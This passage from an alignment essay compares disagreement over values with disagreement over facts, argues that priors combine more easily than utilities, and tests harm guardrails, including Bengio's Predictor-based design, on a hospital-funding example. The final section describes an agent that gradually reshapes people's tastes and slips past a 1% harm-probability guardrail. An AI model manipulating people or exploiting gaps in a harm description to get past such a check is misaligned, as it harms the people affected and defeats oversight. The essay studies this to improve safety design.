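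Shared goals didn't produce agreement either. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on a popular podcast, notes that the participants remain divided even though they all want AI to benefit humanity and to avoid catastrophe. It sorts the disputed premises into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Only the moral premises are strictly about values, though a dispute over how to define a word like "harm" can come close to a dispute about values.

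Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence of disagreement about values at every level. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a puzzle about gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. In a 1974 study of the paradox, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values.

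We can't compare these findings with the 7.7 bits on a common scale, so we can't use them to say which kind of disagreement is larger. But the two kinds differ in how far new evidence could resolve them. The sceptics and the concerned could write down today which events of the next ten years would change their minds, and by how much. Two people who disagree about whether deceiving a patient harms her may already agree on every fact about what happened to her.

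### Why a prior looks easier

A prior can be wrong as long as it gives the truth enough weight for the evidence to correct it, whereas a reward function has to be right from the start. The AI would not have learned from the hospital's accounts that reserves mattered, because by its own standard it was doing better every month. People had to notice the problem and change the goal.

People who disagree can also combine priors much more easily than values. If two laboratories mix their priors in equal shares, the mixture's total log loss is at most one bit higher than that of the better prior, however many forecasts it makes. With 1,000 priors in equal shares, the difference is at most ten bits. This works because probabilities share a scale. Utilities have no shared scale, because multiplying all of one person's scores by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged. Suppose one patient scores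 a quiet ward 1 and a sociable ward 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The totals are tied. If the second patient uses scores of 0 and 10 instead, the sociable ward wins, although neither patient's preferences have changed. Cross and colleagues had to assume a calibrated scale in one of their models for this reason. They also cite recent work that disputes whether a reward function can fully describe human preferences.

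Even a rough description of harm can help a lot. Suppose the hospital's managers still ask for as much treatment as possible, but also tell a guardrail to treat reserves below 2 million as a harmful event. The AI then spends 8 million on treatment and keeps 2 million in reserve, for a true value of −0.14. If they set the limit at 4 million, the value is −0.02. The best possible value is −0.01, and without a limit it could have been −22,026. The managers only needed to name reserves and pick a sensible minimum, without knowing how to trade treatment against reserves. This supports the view of Bengio and colleagues that H can be imperfect.

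### What the managers forgot to mention

The limit on reserves protects only the reserves. If the AI can also save money by neglecting the building, the managers need a limit for that too, and so on for every attribute the AI might sacrifice. Designers who use guardrails don't need to get the trade-offs exactly right, but they still have to cover everything that matters.

Bengio and colleagues can reply that this is why they describe harm in ordinary language. "Serious damage to the hospital" covers reserves, buildings and many things that no manager would think to list, but only because the system gives enough weight to readings of the phrase that include them. These weights replace the list that nobody could write, and they come from the prior and from evidence of how people use words.

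For familiar harms that evidence is plentiful, and the weights should be about right whatever prior the designers chose. This is an improvement over a reward function, and it may be enough for a system that only answers questions. But Bengio also wants to build agents on the same foundation. Such an agent would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Its search would then optimize against the description of harm, including the parts of its meaning that ordinary usage has never tested.

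Suppose an agent could gradually change people's tastes until they were content with much worse lives. A change could count as harmful if people object to it afterwards, or if they would have objected beforehand had they known what was coming. Only the second definition counts this change as harmful. Nearly every recorded harm fits both definitions, so the data barely separate them. If the first definition is ten bits shorter, the second has a weight of about 0.1%, and a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% probability of harm lets the agent go ahead. Asking people about this case in advance would probably settle which definition to use, as one verdict did for the deceived patient, but somebody would have to think of the case first.
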